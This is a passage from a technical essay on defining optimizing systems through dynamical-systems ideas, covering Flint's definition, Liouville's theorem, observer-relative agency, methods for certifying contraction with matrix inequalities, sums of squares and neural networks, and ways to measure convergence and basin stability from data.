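Contraction responds differently to added variables. The continuous counterpart of a reset bit is a variable that decays to zero, and adding one cannot raise the contraction rate, because the direction that contracts most slowly limits it. But if the added variable never changes, like the robot's stored goal, the system no longer contracts.

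| Variables added | Basin-to-target ratio | Contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Always return to zero | Rises | Stays, at the same rate or a lower one |
| Never change | Stays the same | Disappears |

If nothing in the computer corresponds to the reset bits, we have described the computer wrongly. If they are real memory, the computer does move from many states to few when it clears them, and the score correctly reflects that. But the score doesn't measure how difficult or impressive the result is. The reader suggested also considering how many other optimizing systems share the same target. This would discount a row of zeros, because very simple devices can produce one.

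### Bottle caps, satellites and billiard tables

Filan objected that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it confines water to a tiny part of the space the water could otherwise occupy. More generally, *Defining optimization* points out that a very small change can greatly reduce the range of a system's future states without adding anything we would call an optimizer. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint replies that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there. The target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

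In one rejoinder, the bottle is in a sealed room and has a special cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Molecules moving around the room eventually hit the cap and get trapped. The same behavior counts as optimization if the basin includes every arrangement of water in the room, but not if it includes only those with all the water inside the bottle, as Flint assumed for the ordinary cap.

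The rejoinder is correct that we can't choose the basin freely, but the target and the law of motion determine it: the basin is the set of all states that lead to the target. By this rule, the ordinary cap fails and the one-way cap passes.

But nobody could make a one-way cap that worked unaided. A flap light enough for a molecule to push open would itself jiggle with heat and let molecules out as often as in. A cold bottle would work, since vapour from the whole room would condense in it, but something would have to keep removing its heat. In discussion, Flint accepts a similar device as an optimizing system.

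The satellite raises a question about forces. Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a push leaves it in a different orbit. (Later in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, but an orbit without drag or thrusters is not one, because it does not attract neighbouring orbits.) Many satellites do have thrusters to hold their orbits. Let s be how many kilometres a satellite is below its intended altitude, and suppose that drag lowers it by 0.1 kilometres a day while the thrusters make up a tenth of the shortfall each day:

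ds/dt = 0.1 − 0.1s

The satellite settles 1 kilometre too low from whichever nearby point it starts. Without thrusters, drag eventually brings it down, so the state it converges to is wreckage on the ground.

If the orbit is the target, the thrusters belong to the optimizing system and drag is a perturbation. If wreckage is the target, the roles are reversed. The verdict doesn't depend on which description an observer uses, because the equation includes both forces, whatever we call them, and determines where the satellite goes. An observer who chooses wreckage as the target will still find that a satellite with working thrusters doesn't converge on it.

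The same critic proposes a new target for the billiard table, with every ball in a pocket. Without friction, the balls would keep moving until they fell in, except in rare cases, such as a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two cushions. On this view the table always tends toward pocketed balls, and friction is a perturbation. But if a constant, ordinary force nearly always stops the table from reaching its target, the table doesn't seem to keep its tendency despite perturbations. To exclude the table on these grounds, we would have to specify which perturbations a system must withstand, and Flint leaves this open.

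Even on the frictionless table, the pockets have to absorb energy. Otherwise a ball that fell in could eventually bounce out again.

### Why a closed system cannot contract

In Hamiltonian mechanics, the standard form of the laws of motion for systems without friction, each position q is paired with a momentum p. The total energy H(q, p) determines how both change:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

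The sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries is the rate of volume change. Each pair (q, p) contributes ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q to this sum, which is zero, so every region of state space keeps its volume as it moves (*Liouville's theorem*).

Volume preservation rules out contraction in any metric. Contraction would shrink a region's volume, measured in that metric, to zero. But because the metric is uniformly positive definite, that volume is always at least a fixed multiple of the region's ordinary volume, which stays constant. A resting point also can't attract all the states around it, because the region they fill would have to shrink toward the point while keeping the same volume.

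Some of the variables can still converge. If H = −qp, then

dq/dt = −q

dp/dt = p

After ten units of time, a patch of starting states has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 in q and stretched by the same factor in p, so someone who recorded only q would see a contracting system.

A friction term leaves out the spreading among molecules. A 5-gram marble that comes down 5 centimetres in its bowl transfers about 0.0025 joules to the molecules around it, which raises their entropy by nearly 10¹⁸ bits at room temperature. Settling reduces the uncertainty in the marble's own position and speed by perhaps 60 bits, even if we measure them down to the scale of its thermal jitter. The damped-spring equation replaces all those molecules with one number, b, so the area in its two variables, position and velocity, shrinks.

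In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C lists three ways an agent can narrow the state of something else without reducing total entropy. It can release heat into the surroundings, record the old state in its memory, or use information it already has. We can illustrate the second and third with two bits. Let s be a bit the agent wants to set to 0, and let a be the agent's memory. The agent first flips a if s is 1, then flips s if a is 1.

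| Start (s, a) | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The four starting states lead to four different final states, as they must if the process is reversible. When the memory a starts at 0, s always ends at 0 and the memory holds the old value of s. When the memory starts at 1, s always ends at 1, so the agent has to clear its memory before it can repeat the task. But if a already matches s, the second step alone sets s to 0, without adding anything to the memory.

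Closed systems also eventually undo their changes. Henri Poincaré proved that if such a system stays within a bounded region of state space, it returns arbitrarily close to almost every state it starts from. *Defining optimization* reaches a similar conclusion about *ergodic* systems, whose trajectories eventually spread over the whole state space, and suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. But a temporary property can last a long time. If 100 gas molecules move freely between two halves of a box and take up a new random arrangement a trillion times a second, they will all be in the left half about once every 40 billion years.

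Flint excludes the universe because almost all its arrangements are already near maximum disorder. The same gas shows that this reason depends on what we count. About 96 percent of the arrangements of the 100 molecules have between 40 and 60 on the left. If those are the target, the gas narrows its state by only 0.05 bits when it spreads out. But if we record only how many molecules are on the left, 21 of the 101 possible states are in the target, and the narrowing is 2.3 bits.

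### The observer's part

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) concludes from the reversibility of physics that agents exist only relative to an observer. Behaviour directed at a goal takes many initial states to few final ones, so it lowers entropy. Conversely, Samengo holds, we can ascribe a goal to any subsystem whose entropy falls. The example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a door between two chambers of gas and opens it only for molecules coming from the right. The gas gathers on the left, so we can ascribe to it the goal of shrinking. If we include the demon's memory, which records where each molecule came from, total entropy stays constant and there is no goal to ascribe. Similarly, we draw the boundary of a plant around the part that grows every spring and leave out the dirt on the ground every autumn.

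Flint instead analyses whole closed systems, because he worries that we might otherwise study an inert part that something outside is moving. But by Liouville's theorem, nothing converges in a complete description of a closed system. Flint acknowledges that a sealed chamber runs down, but thinks this is no more serious than the eventual decay of a house with a thermostat. That reply doesn't resolve the problem, because it only addresses the distant future and Liouville's theorem applies from the start.

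One reader gives the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil and air. Its growth releases heat and gas, so the atoms can be arranged in more ways afterward than before. We see convergence because we look at the mushroom and ignore the heat. Flint does the same when he defines a tree's target by its size, without mentioning the heat it releases.

Samengo thinks there are limits on where observers can find goals. The boundary has to let ordered matter or energy in and disorder out, and whether it does is a physical fact. Ascribing a goal must also help us predict. If the demon stopped working on weekends, saying the gas has the goal of shrinking would give wrong predictions on those days.

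Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument to agency in general. They argue that we can't measure a system's agency without choosing its boundary, the causal variables, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. For example, a fixed rule that maps inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting requires a change in how it responds to the same input. They call these choices arbitrary and leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

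That objection identifies an unwelcome consequence of the view but doesn't show that the view is false. It also depends on the assumption that nothing relative to a frame can be objective. A passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both speeds are facts. The choice of frame also isn't entirely free, at least for convergence. If we draw a boundary around a random handful of air molecules, we won't find them converging on anything.

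### Repairing the definition

The time limit T that Flint suggests deals with the sealed chamber example, but the target can then depend on T. A satellite with fuel for five years converges on its orbit if T is one year and on wreckage if T is a century. A time limit doesn't avoid Liouville's theorem, which holds over any period.

His other suggestion, an outside source of power, is more useful if we add an outlet for entropy. A heater in a perfectly insulated chamber only makes it hotter. One of Flint's readers proposed that a system that narrows its state by X bits must send at least X bits of entropy outside. The system is then no longer closed, and we have to say where it ends. But we don't have to say which part of it does the optimizing, so Flint can still treat a tree as a single system.

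We could also describe systems only by large-scale variables, though most sets of these variables don't determine their own future. Daniel C uses large-scale states that are approximately *Markovian*, meaning that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state. A marble's position and velocity together pass this test, but its position alone does not. The test excludes many arbitrary descriptions, but bits that a computer resets to zero pass it easily.

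To exclude more of them, we might prefer the simplest description, but people may disagree about what is simple. There is a related disagreement about entropy. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* (2024) presents it as relative to an observer who interacts with the system. Daniel C argues that it should be objective, because the free space in a demon's memory limits how much more the demon can do, whatever anyone believes about the memory's contents. He therefore measures entropy by the length of the shortest computer program that prints an encoding of the state. This length depends on the computer, but reportedly differs little between any two realistic computers.

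We have to choose the large-scale states before we can apply this measure, so we can't use it to choose them. It also still counts the reset bits almost in full, because a thousand random bits usually take about a thousand bits to describe and a thousand zeros take very few.

Description length is more helpful for choosing targets. Suppose 15 numbered billiard balls come to rest, and someone afterwards declares that their final positions were the target. On a table 2.5 metres by 1.25, specifying those positions to the nearest millimetre takes about 320 bits. If we subtract the length of the target's description from the amount of narrowing, the apparent gain of 320 bits disappears. "Every ball in a pocket" is a much shorter description, so a table that reliably reached that state would keep most of its score after the subtraction.

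## Computing and learning certificates

After choosing the variables, we still have to find a certificate. Converse theorems prove that one exists, but they usually build it from the system's whole future, which we don't know. In practice, people choose a general formula with adjustable coefficients, let a computer adjust them, and then check the result. Checking is often harder, because the condition has to hold at infinitely many states.

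### Matrix inequalities

In a linear system the Jacobian J is the same everywhere, and a constant metric M is enough. For a given rate λ, the contraction condition is then a single *linear matrix inequality*:

MJ + JᵀM ≤ −2λM

The unknown entries of M appear only to the first power, so the average of any two solutions is also a solution. This makes the problem convex, and a computer can either find a solution or show that there is none. This takes a modest amount of computation, since M has only 5,050 different entries even for 100 variables.

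A nonlinear system has a different inequality at every state. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses a test system for which the answer is known:

dx/dt = −x

dy/dt = −y + x²

The region is the square where x and y are both between −2 and 2, and the required rate is 0.4. Ordinary distance fails to meet this rate where |x| > 0.6, but the constant diagonal matrix M with entries 12 and 1 meets it throughout the square. The matrix MJ + JᵀM + 0.8M has rows (−14.4, 2x) and (2x, −1.2), and it has no positive eigenvalue as long as 4x² is at most 14.4 × 1.2, which holds for |x| up to about 2.08. It is enough to check x = −2 and x = 2, because the matrix for any x in between is a weighted average of the matrices at these two ends.

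The same shortcut works for other systems if the Jacobian always lies between a finite number of extreme cases. Ten independently varying entries give 1,024 extreme cases, and twenty give about a million. A constant metric also becomes less informative as the region grows. If x can be as large as 20, the first entry of M has to be more than 1,100, and the bound on the effect of a disturbance grows with the square root of that entry.

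### Sums of squares

If the equations are polynomials, we can sometimes prove the inequality by algebra. Let a small displacement in the test system be a in x and b in y. We have to show that 14.4a² − 4xab + 1.2b² is never negative while x is between −2 and 2. This expression equals

(16/15)a² + (10/3)(4 − x²)a² + (6/5)(b − (5/3)xa)²

and no term in it can be negative in that range. Anyone can multiply it out to confirm the proof.

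A *sum-of-squares program* searches for an expression of this kind. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* uses such programs to search for the metric as well, by treating its coefficients as unknowns. The search is again a convex problem with matrix inequalities. Preciado notes that it can also handle a pendulum if we replace sin θ and cos θ with two new variables whose squares add up to 1.

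Tsukamoto and colleagues warn that the problem grows exponentially with the number of variables and basis functions. If we fix the degree of the polynomials, it grows more slowly but still steeply. For example, to write a polynomial of degree four as a sum of squares, the computer has to find a matrix with 6 rows for two variables, 28 for six, and 1,326 for fifty.

A sum-of-squares program can reject a valid certificate, because some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares. The best-known example is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which Theodore Motzkin found in the 1960s.

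### Grids and basis functions

Giesl and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require polynomials. They write the metric as a weighted sum of many bump-shaped functions, each centred on a different point of the region, and choose the weights so that the metric satisfies a differential equation at those points. The equation may fail between the points, so they divide the region into small triangles, replace the metric with one that varies linearly across each triangle, and test finitely many inequalities at the corners, with an allowance for what could happen inside. They prove that this always succeeds for an exponentially stable resting point if the centres are dense enough and the triangles small enough. But we don't know in advance how small the triangles must be, so after a failed run we can't tell whether they were too large or the system doesn't converge.

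Preciado uses a simpler grid to check learned metrics. Suppose the largest eigenvalue in the contraction condition changes by at most R per unit of distance, and every state is within τ of a grid point. If the eigenvalue is at most −Rτ at every grid point, it can't be positive anywhere. With R = 50, the eigenvalue must be at most −1.2 at every point of a 121 by 121 grid on the test square, or at most −0.07 at every point of a 2,001 by 2,001 grid.

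The number of points needed grows very fast with the number of variables. Preciado estimates from the margins in these experiments that a check would need about 250,000 points for two variables, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six. At a billion points a second, the check would take about four minutes for four variables and 13 years for six. These figures depend on the ratio of margin to slope staying the same as variables are added, which nobody has tested.

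### Neural networks

A neural network can represent much more complicated metrics. If the network outputs a matrix L and we set M = αI + LᵀL, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number, then M is positive definite whatever the network's weights are. Training penalizes the network at sampled states where the contraction inequality fails. A low penalty doesn't prove that the inequality holds between the samples, so a separate program checks the result. A *counterexample-guided* method adds the states that fail the check to the training data, and repeats training and checking until the check succeeds or time runs out.

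Such a loop can get stuck for reasons unrelated to the system. On a grid of 121 by 121 points, 19 of Preciado's 20 runs stalled because training required a smaller margin than the check did. On a grid of 2,001 by 2,001, with the training margin tied to the check, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. L was a simple polynomial in these runs. When L was a small neural network instead, 13 of 20 runs succeeded on a grid of 64 million points, and only one of those 13 metrics also passed on the grid of 2,001 by 2,001. Preciado points out that learning a metric was unnecessary here, since the constant metric with entries 12 and 1 already works.

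A more efficient check works with whole boxes of states. For the earlier system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x²/2, we have dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, and we want to prove that this is negative between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9. On that interval x² is at least 0.01 and x⁴ is at most 0.66, which only shows that dV/dt is below 0.65. But if we cut the interval at 0.31, 0.55, 0.74 and 0.86, the same estimate gives a negative upper bound on every piece. The estimate never gives a negative bound on a piece that begins at 0, however short the piece is, so such checks usually leave out a small region around the target.

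*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for expressions containing neural networks. It uses sloping bounds, which are tighter than constant ones, and processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics chip. It can verify the condition, find a state that violates it, or run out of time without an answer. Li and colleagues report that older methods based on logic solvers or integer programming scale poorly. Cutting up boxes can also scale poorly, since in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables.

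*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) makes the condition easier for such a program to check by comparing the distance between two nearby states before and after one step of the system, which avoids both matrix inequalities and the Jacobian. This produced the first verified neural contraction metric for a pendulum controlled by a neural network. A pendulum has only two variables, but the program has to search over four because it considers pairs of states.

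### Certifying a fitted model

All these methods need the equations of motion. Without them, we can fit a model to data and look for a certificate for that model. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) trains a metric on trajectories simulated with a learned model of the actuator. The training objective is for the contraction inequality to hold on stable trajectories and fail on unstable ones.

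Tsukamoto and colleagues treat the error in a contracting model's velocity as a disturbance. If this error never exceeds ε, the earlier bound implies that the distance between the model's trajectory and the real system's eventually falls to at most (ε/λ)√κ.

But this doesn't show that the real system contracts. Suppose the model is dx/dt = −x, while the real system is

dx/dt = −x + 0.01 sin(200x)

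The model is never wrong by more than 0.01, and it contracts at rate 1. The real system has an unstable resting point at 0 and stable ones at about 0.0095 and −0.0095, so two trajectories that start on opposite sides of 0 never converge. Both stay within 0.01 of the model's prediction, as the bound guarantees.

To conclude that the real system contracts, we also have to bound the error in the model's Jacobian, which is as large as 2 here. Preciado derives a condition that combines the two errors. For the test system, it allows a certain kind of error only up to about 0.003, in a region where the system's speed reaches 6. The condition is conservative, since the inequality still held at all sampled states when the error was four times larger. The main difficulty is that bounding the Jacobian error requires knowledge of the real system beyond a finite set of measurements.

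### Learning from trajectories alone

In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) learn certificates without a model of the system. They assume that the unknown law doesn't change with time, that we can record the full state, and that we have n trajectories whose starting states are drawn independently from the same distribution. A computer then searches a family of functions for one that satisfies the certificate condition, with some margin, at every moment of every recorded trajectory. For a Lyapunov function, this search requires only the states and their velocities.

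For a contraction metric we also need to know how small displacements change, which normally requires the Jacobian. Boffi and colleagues start two trajectories very close together and use the difference between them as δx. If δv is the rate at which this difference changes, the condition is

2δxᵀMδv + δxᵀ(dM/dt)δx ≤ −2λδxᵀMδx

Everything here except M and the chosen rate λ comes from the recordings. The experimenter must start the system twice from almost the same state, which is easy in a simulator but hardly possible with a live animal such as a woodpecker.

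Their main result is that, with high confidence, a new trajectory from the same distribution of starting states violates the learned certificate with probability at most about k/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here k is the effective number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of training trajectories. In one experiment, a controller returned a simulated four-legged robot to standing after a random shove. After training on 50,000 trajectories, the typical upper bound on the violation rate was 1.1 percent. In another, they learned a metric for gradient flow with six variables from 4,000 samples. The metric rarely satisfied the contraction condition at the full rate λ, but at 99 percent of that rate the bound on violations was 5.4 percent.

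A low violation rate does not show where the violations are. If they fill a cube that takes up 0.1 percent of the sampled region's volume, the cube is 3 percent as wide as the region when there are two variables and 32 percent as wide when there are six.

Boffi and colleagues therefore also assume that the system contracts in some metric, which we need not know. The learned metric is then valid, at a slightly lower rate, everywhere except in a part of the state space that shrinks as the violation rate falls. Tsukamoto and colleagues restate this theorem and say it shows that a metric learned from data "indeed guarantees contraction" of the unknown system. This is misleading, because the theorem assumes that the system contracts and guarantees only that the learned metric is a good one. Someone who wants to find out whether a system contracts can use only the weaker statement about new trajectories.

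The corresponding theorem for Lyapunov functions assumes that trajectories starting close together stay close. The learned function then works outside a small ball around the target, but shrinking that ball to a tenth of the size of the region requires on the order of 10⁴k trajectories for two variables and 10¹²k for six. Boffi and colleagues say that this growth is unavoidable unless we assume more about the system.

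### How much 3,000 samples show

Suppose we choose a candidate before seeing any data, and 3,000 independent trajectories show no violation. If the true violation rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 0.001. We can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1 percent. For n trajectories, the limit is roughly 3/n. Each trajectory counts once, however many moments it contains, because successive moments of one trajectory are not independent.

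If we fit the candidate to the same 3,000 trajectories, the absence of violations is less impressive, because we chose the candidate to have none. When the search is a convex problem with d adjustable coefficients, a theorem about random convex programs gives the allowance. With n samples, the 95 percent limit is the value of p at which

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where the sum runs from i = 0 to d − 1 and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from n. For d = 1 this is the same calculation as before. For 3,000 samples without a violation, the limits are as follows.

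| How we chose the candidate | Violation rate below |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0.1% |
| Picked from 1,000 candidates fixed in advance | 0.33% |
| Fitted, 10 coefficients | 0.52% |
| Fitted, 100 coefficients | 3.9% |
| Fitted, 1,000 coefficients | 35% |

The number of coefficients in a metric grows quickly with the number of variables. A metric whose entries are quadratic polynomials has 18 coefficients for two variables and 588 for six. With 588 coefficients, 3,000 samples only bound the violation rate at about 21 percent, and lowering that bound to 1 percent would take roughly 63,000 samples. For a neural network, which may have more weights than there are samples, the theorem doesn't help, because the search isn't convex.

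The usual remedy is to keep some of the data for testing. If a candidate passes on 3,000 fresh trajectories, the limit is 0.1 percent again, however many parameters it has. Boffi and colleagues tried this with the four-legged robot, setting aside a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories. The typical bound rose from 1.1 to 2 percent because the test used fewer trajectories. But if we adjust the candidate after looking at its failures, the same trajectories are no longer fresh for another test.

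A system can have an undetected second attractor even when the limit is 0.1 percent. If 0.02 percent of the starting states lead to it, 3,000 trajectories from random starting states will all miss it 55 percent of the time.

### Using known structure

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, compare such sampling guarantees with two alternatives. One is to start the system once in every cell of a grid and use a limit on how fast the certificate condition can change between grid points. For a deterministic system, this gives a non-probabilistic guarantee, but the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Samari and colleagues think both random sampling and grids are mainly suited to simulators, where independent runs are easy to produce.

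The other alternative relies on knowing what form the equations take. Suppose we know that a system with two variables is linear and moves in discrete steps. Its law has four unknown coefficients, and each recorded step gives two equations. Two steps of a single trajectory therefore determine the law, provided there is no noise and the states where the two steps start are not multiples of each other.

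*From Dissipativity Property to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks* (2025) deals with networks whose connections are unknown but in which doubling the state doubles the velocity. Such a system behaves the same way at every distance from the origin, apart from scale, so data from a limited region can support a conclusion about all states. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that the system has this form, which would be hard to justify for an animal such as a woodpecker.

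### Contraction by design

Some methods build a system to contract rather than check whether it does. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) trains a program to move a robot the way an expert does. The program's design makes its trajectories approach each other exponentially for every possible value of its parameters, so they do this even if training goes badly or stops early. The aim is to handle starting points the expert never used. From such a point, a program that only converges to the target may take a very different route from the expert's, whereas a contracting one soon moves much as the expert would.

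The contraction of such a program is real, but it is no evidence about the expert. To see why, take the simplest model of this kind:

dx/dt = −(1 + w²)(x − c)

The model contracts at a rate of at least 1 for every w and c. We can fit it to the marble in syrup on a track with two hollows, dx/dt = x − x³, using velocities measured at evenly spaced positions between −1.2 and 1.2. The best fit is w = 0 and c = 0. In the fitted model, every trajectory converges to the ridge at 0, where the marble almost never stops.

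Abyaneh and colleagues avoid such bad fits by assuming that all the expert's demonstrations end at the same target. The guarantee applies to the program's planned path, which a separate controller turns into commands for the robot's joints, so whether the robot's actual motion contracts depends on that controller and on the robot's mechanics.

A weaker approach is to encourage contraction during training. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a controller for legged robots by trial and error, together with a contraction metric, and adds a penalty whenever the contraction inequality fails. Demanding faster contraction makes learning harder. The penalty doesn't guarantee contraction, so we would still have to check the finished controller. If it passes, the robot and its controller do contract, but the penalty explains this, so we need not suppose that contraction emerged from learning to walk.

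A penalty that stays above zero doesn't prove that the system isn't contracting. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) notes that some of its penalty terms encode conditions that are sufficient for contraction but not necessary.

### The reach of a certificate

A certificate holds only in the region where someone checked it, and trajectories may leave that region. In Preciado's test system, a trajectory that starts at the corner x = y = 2 leaves the square immediately, and y rises to 2.25 before it falls. The contraction inequality holds throughout the square, but this guarantees nothing about the trajectory while it is outside.

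A certificate learned from data also depends on which starting states and variables we recorded. One example is the robot that moves to a position stored in its memory. If the memory holds 2 in every trial and we record only the robot's position, all the trials will fit a contraction metric with rate 1. The sampling guarantee is correct for further trials of the same kind, but it doesn't cover a trial in which someone has changed the memory to 5. The length of the recordings matters too, because they can't show a violation that would occur after they end.

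A search may find no certificate because the formula is too simple, the required rate is too high, the grid is too coarse or the training is too short. Samari and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion from a failed search for a barrier certificate, a similar function used to prove that a system stays out of an unsafe region.

To show that no contraction metric exists, we need different evidence. For example, two recordings might show a system with a fixed law coming to rest at different points. If the recorded variables make up the full state, then no contraction metric exists on any connected region that contains both points and that no trajectory leaves.

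## Measuring convergence in observed behaviour

We often have neither a system's equations nor enough data to learn a certificate, but we can still measure how quickly its trajectories approach each other and how often it recovers from disturbances.

### Separation rates

If two trajectories start a small distance D₀ apart, the distance between them after time t is roughly

D(t) = D₀e^(rt)

where r is the *separation rate*. It is positive if the trajectories move apart and negative if they approach each other. Suppose the distance falls from 8 to 1 in 3 seconds. Then

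r = ln(1/8)/3 = −0.69 per second

which means that the distance halves every second. The long-run average of r for very small displacements is the *largest Lyapunov exponent*. For the Lorenz system it is 0.906, and for a system with contraction rate λ it is −λ or lower.

Any two readings of the distance give a rate, even if the decline is not exponential. If the distances at successive seconds are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the rate is −0.69 throughout. Distances of 8, 5.7, 3.3 and 1 also fall from 8 to 1 in three seconds, but the rate changes from −0.34 in the first second to −1.2 in the last. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* therefore advises accepting a rate only if the logarithm of the distance follows a reasonably straight line. It warns against relying on such a rate for the intervals between a healthy person's heartbeats. Similar stretches of these intervals soon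 diverge, but the plots of the logarithm are so curved that the rate depends mostly on how the analyst sets up the calculation.

The simplest way to get a pair of trajectories is to start the system twice from nearly the same state. If we have only one long record, we can look for moments when the system returns very close to an earlier state, and compare what follows the earlier and later visits. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* applies this method to laser data. The method suits systems that keep moving, but a system that has come to rest provides no new pairs.

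*Equation-Free Period-Aware Forecast-Error Contraction for Estimating Negative Largest Lyapunov Exponents* (Velichko, N'Gbo and Pham, 2026) uses many short runs instead. The method predicts how a run will continue by averaging the continuations of the few other runs that began most like it. When the runs converge, the prediction error shrinks as the method predicts further ahead, and how fast it shrinks gives an estimate of r. For the rule new x = 2.7x(1 − x), where the true rate is −0.357 per step, 500 runs gave almost exactly that figure. When the coefficient was varied between 3.5 and 4, the method produced an acceptable estimate in 92 of the 112 cases where the rate was negative.

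### Noise, short records and shared inputs

Noise limits how long we can watch a distance shrink. Suppose that measurement errors make even identical states look about 0.5 apart. A distance that starts at 8 and halves every second reaches 0.5 after four seconds, and later readings stay near 0.5. Comparing the first reading with the one at ten seconds would give a rate of −0.28 instead of −0.69. If the system converged twice as fast, only two seconds of data would be useful, so faster convergence is harder to measure. Velichko and colleagues found a bias toward zero even in simulations without noise, because the runs became numerically indistinguishable too soon.

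In short records, the early rate may differ from the later one. In the earlier two-variable example, the distance between trajectories rose from 1.4 to 4.1 before it fell. Velichko and colleagues warn that early data can lie almost perfectly on a straight line with the wrong slope. They therefore repeat the calculation after removing different amounts from the start of each run, and reject a rate that appears only once. Estimates from short records are also more affected by chance. *Dynamic Stability Analysis of Progressive Supranuclear Palsy Affected Gait*, a study of how people with a brain disease walk, says to expect about 30 percent variability in estimates from 14 strides, and cites better precision at 150.

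Shared inputs can produce convergence that a system would not show by itself. Two identical, unconnected clocks that would otherwise stay half a second apart can synchronize if both receive the same random jolts. *Phase reduction approach to synchronization of nonlinear oscillators* (2017) describes an experiment in which a flashing LED repeated its behaviour whenever it received the same sequence of random impulses. *Common Noise-Induced Group-Level Synchronization Between Uncoupled Groups of Oscillators* (2026) reports the same effect in single neurons, and adds that oscillators no longer synchronize fully if each also receives its own noise. *Effect of noise on coupled chaotic systems* notes that the trajectories can converge on a very random path.

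Contraction concerns trajectories under the same inputs, so an experimenter who wants to measure it should give both copies of the system the same inputs. Convergence in this test does not show that the system has a target, but the experimenter can check for one by giving the copies different inputs. For example, two thermometers in the same room soon agree, whatever they showed at first, but they would disagree in rooms at different temperatures. Two heated rooms with thermostats set to 20 degrees reach about the same temperature even if it is freezing outside one and cool outside the other.

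### Sampling the basin

*The Effects of Rhythmic Sensory Cues*, another study of walking, notes that separation rates reflect the response to very small disturbances that occur naturally. They may not show whether the same person would stay upright after tripping. For large disturbances, *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of abrupt climate changes, uses *basin stability*, the probability that a system returns to an attractor after a random perturbation.

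Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, estimate this probability by drawing N disturbed states at random and following the system from each until it is clear where it ends up. The estimate is the share of runs that return. If the true probability is S, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(S(1 − S)/N)

For example, if 180 of 200 runs return, the estimate is 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.02. The formula for the standard error does not include the number of variables, so 200 runs give as precise an estimate for a system with a hundred variables as for a marble with two. The estimate tells us the basin's size but not its shape.

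If every run returns, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though failures may be possible but rare. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016), which simulated 200 disturbances at each of 5,000 network nodes, avoids this with the Agresti–Coull method. The usual form of this method adds two imaginary returns and two imaginary failures to the results. Two hundred returns in 200 runs then count as 202 in 204, which gives 0.99 with a standard error of 0.007.

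Basin stability depends on which perturbations we choose. Suppose that a marble leaves its bowl whenever a shove pushes it faster than 1 metre per second. If we choose speeds evenly between 0 and 0.8 metres per second, the marble's basin stability is 1. If we choose them between 0 and 2, it is 0.5, and between 0 and 10 it is 0.1. All three figures are correct, so we can't tell much from any of them without knowing the range of speeds.

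We also have to decide how long to wait. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) uses a version of basin stability with a time limit, which approaches ordinary basin stability as the limit grows. If noise acts on the system, the same starting state may lead back to the attractor in one run and not in the next. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) shows that each run is still a yes-or-no experiment and the sampling error is the same, but the result is an average chance of returning rather than the size of a region.

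The share of runs that end at each attractor can be estimated reliably even when the basins are complicated. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with several attractors, whose basins have fractal boundaries. When they changed the precision of the arithmetic, some individual runs ended at a different attractor, but the shares hardly changed. The method failed for *riddled* basins, in which states that lead to another attractor lie arbitrarily close to every state in the basin. For these basins, the estimates varied by up to 50 percent.

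If a system is at rest and nothing disturbs it, a record of its behaviour reveals nothing about the basin. Consider three laws:

dx/dt = −x

dx/dt = −x + x³

dx/dt = x

All three laws have a resting point at 0. Under the first law every state leads there, under the second only those between −1 and 1 do, and under the third every other state moves away. But if x starts at exactly 0, all three laws produce only zeros. Small natural disturbances would soon let us identify the third law, but would hardly help us distinguish the first two, which are almost identical near 0. The same problem arises with a settled cycle, and Velichko and colleagues note that cutting a record of the cycle into pieces does not recreate the disturbances we would need to see.

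### Lee and McShea's two measures

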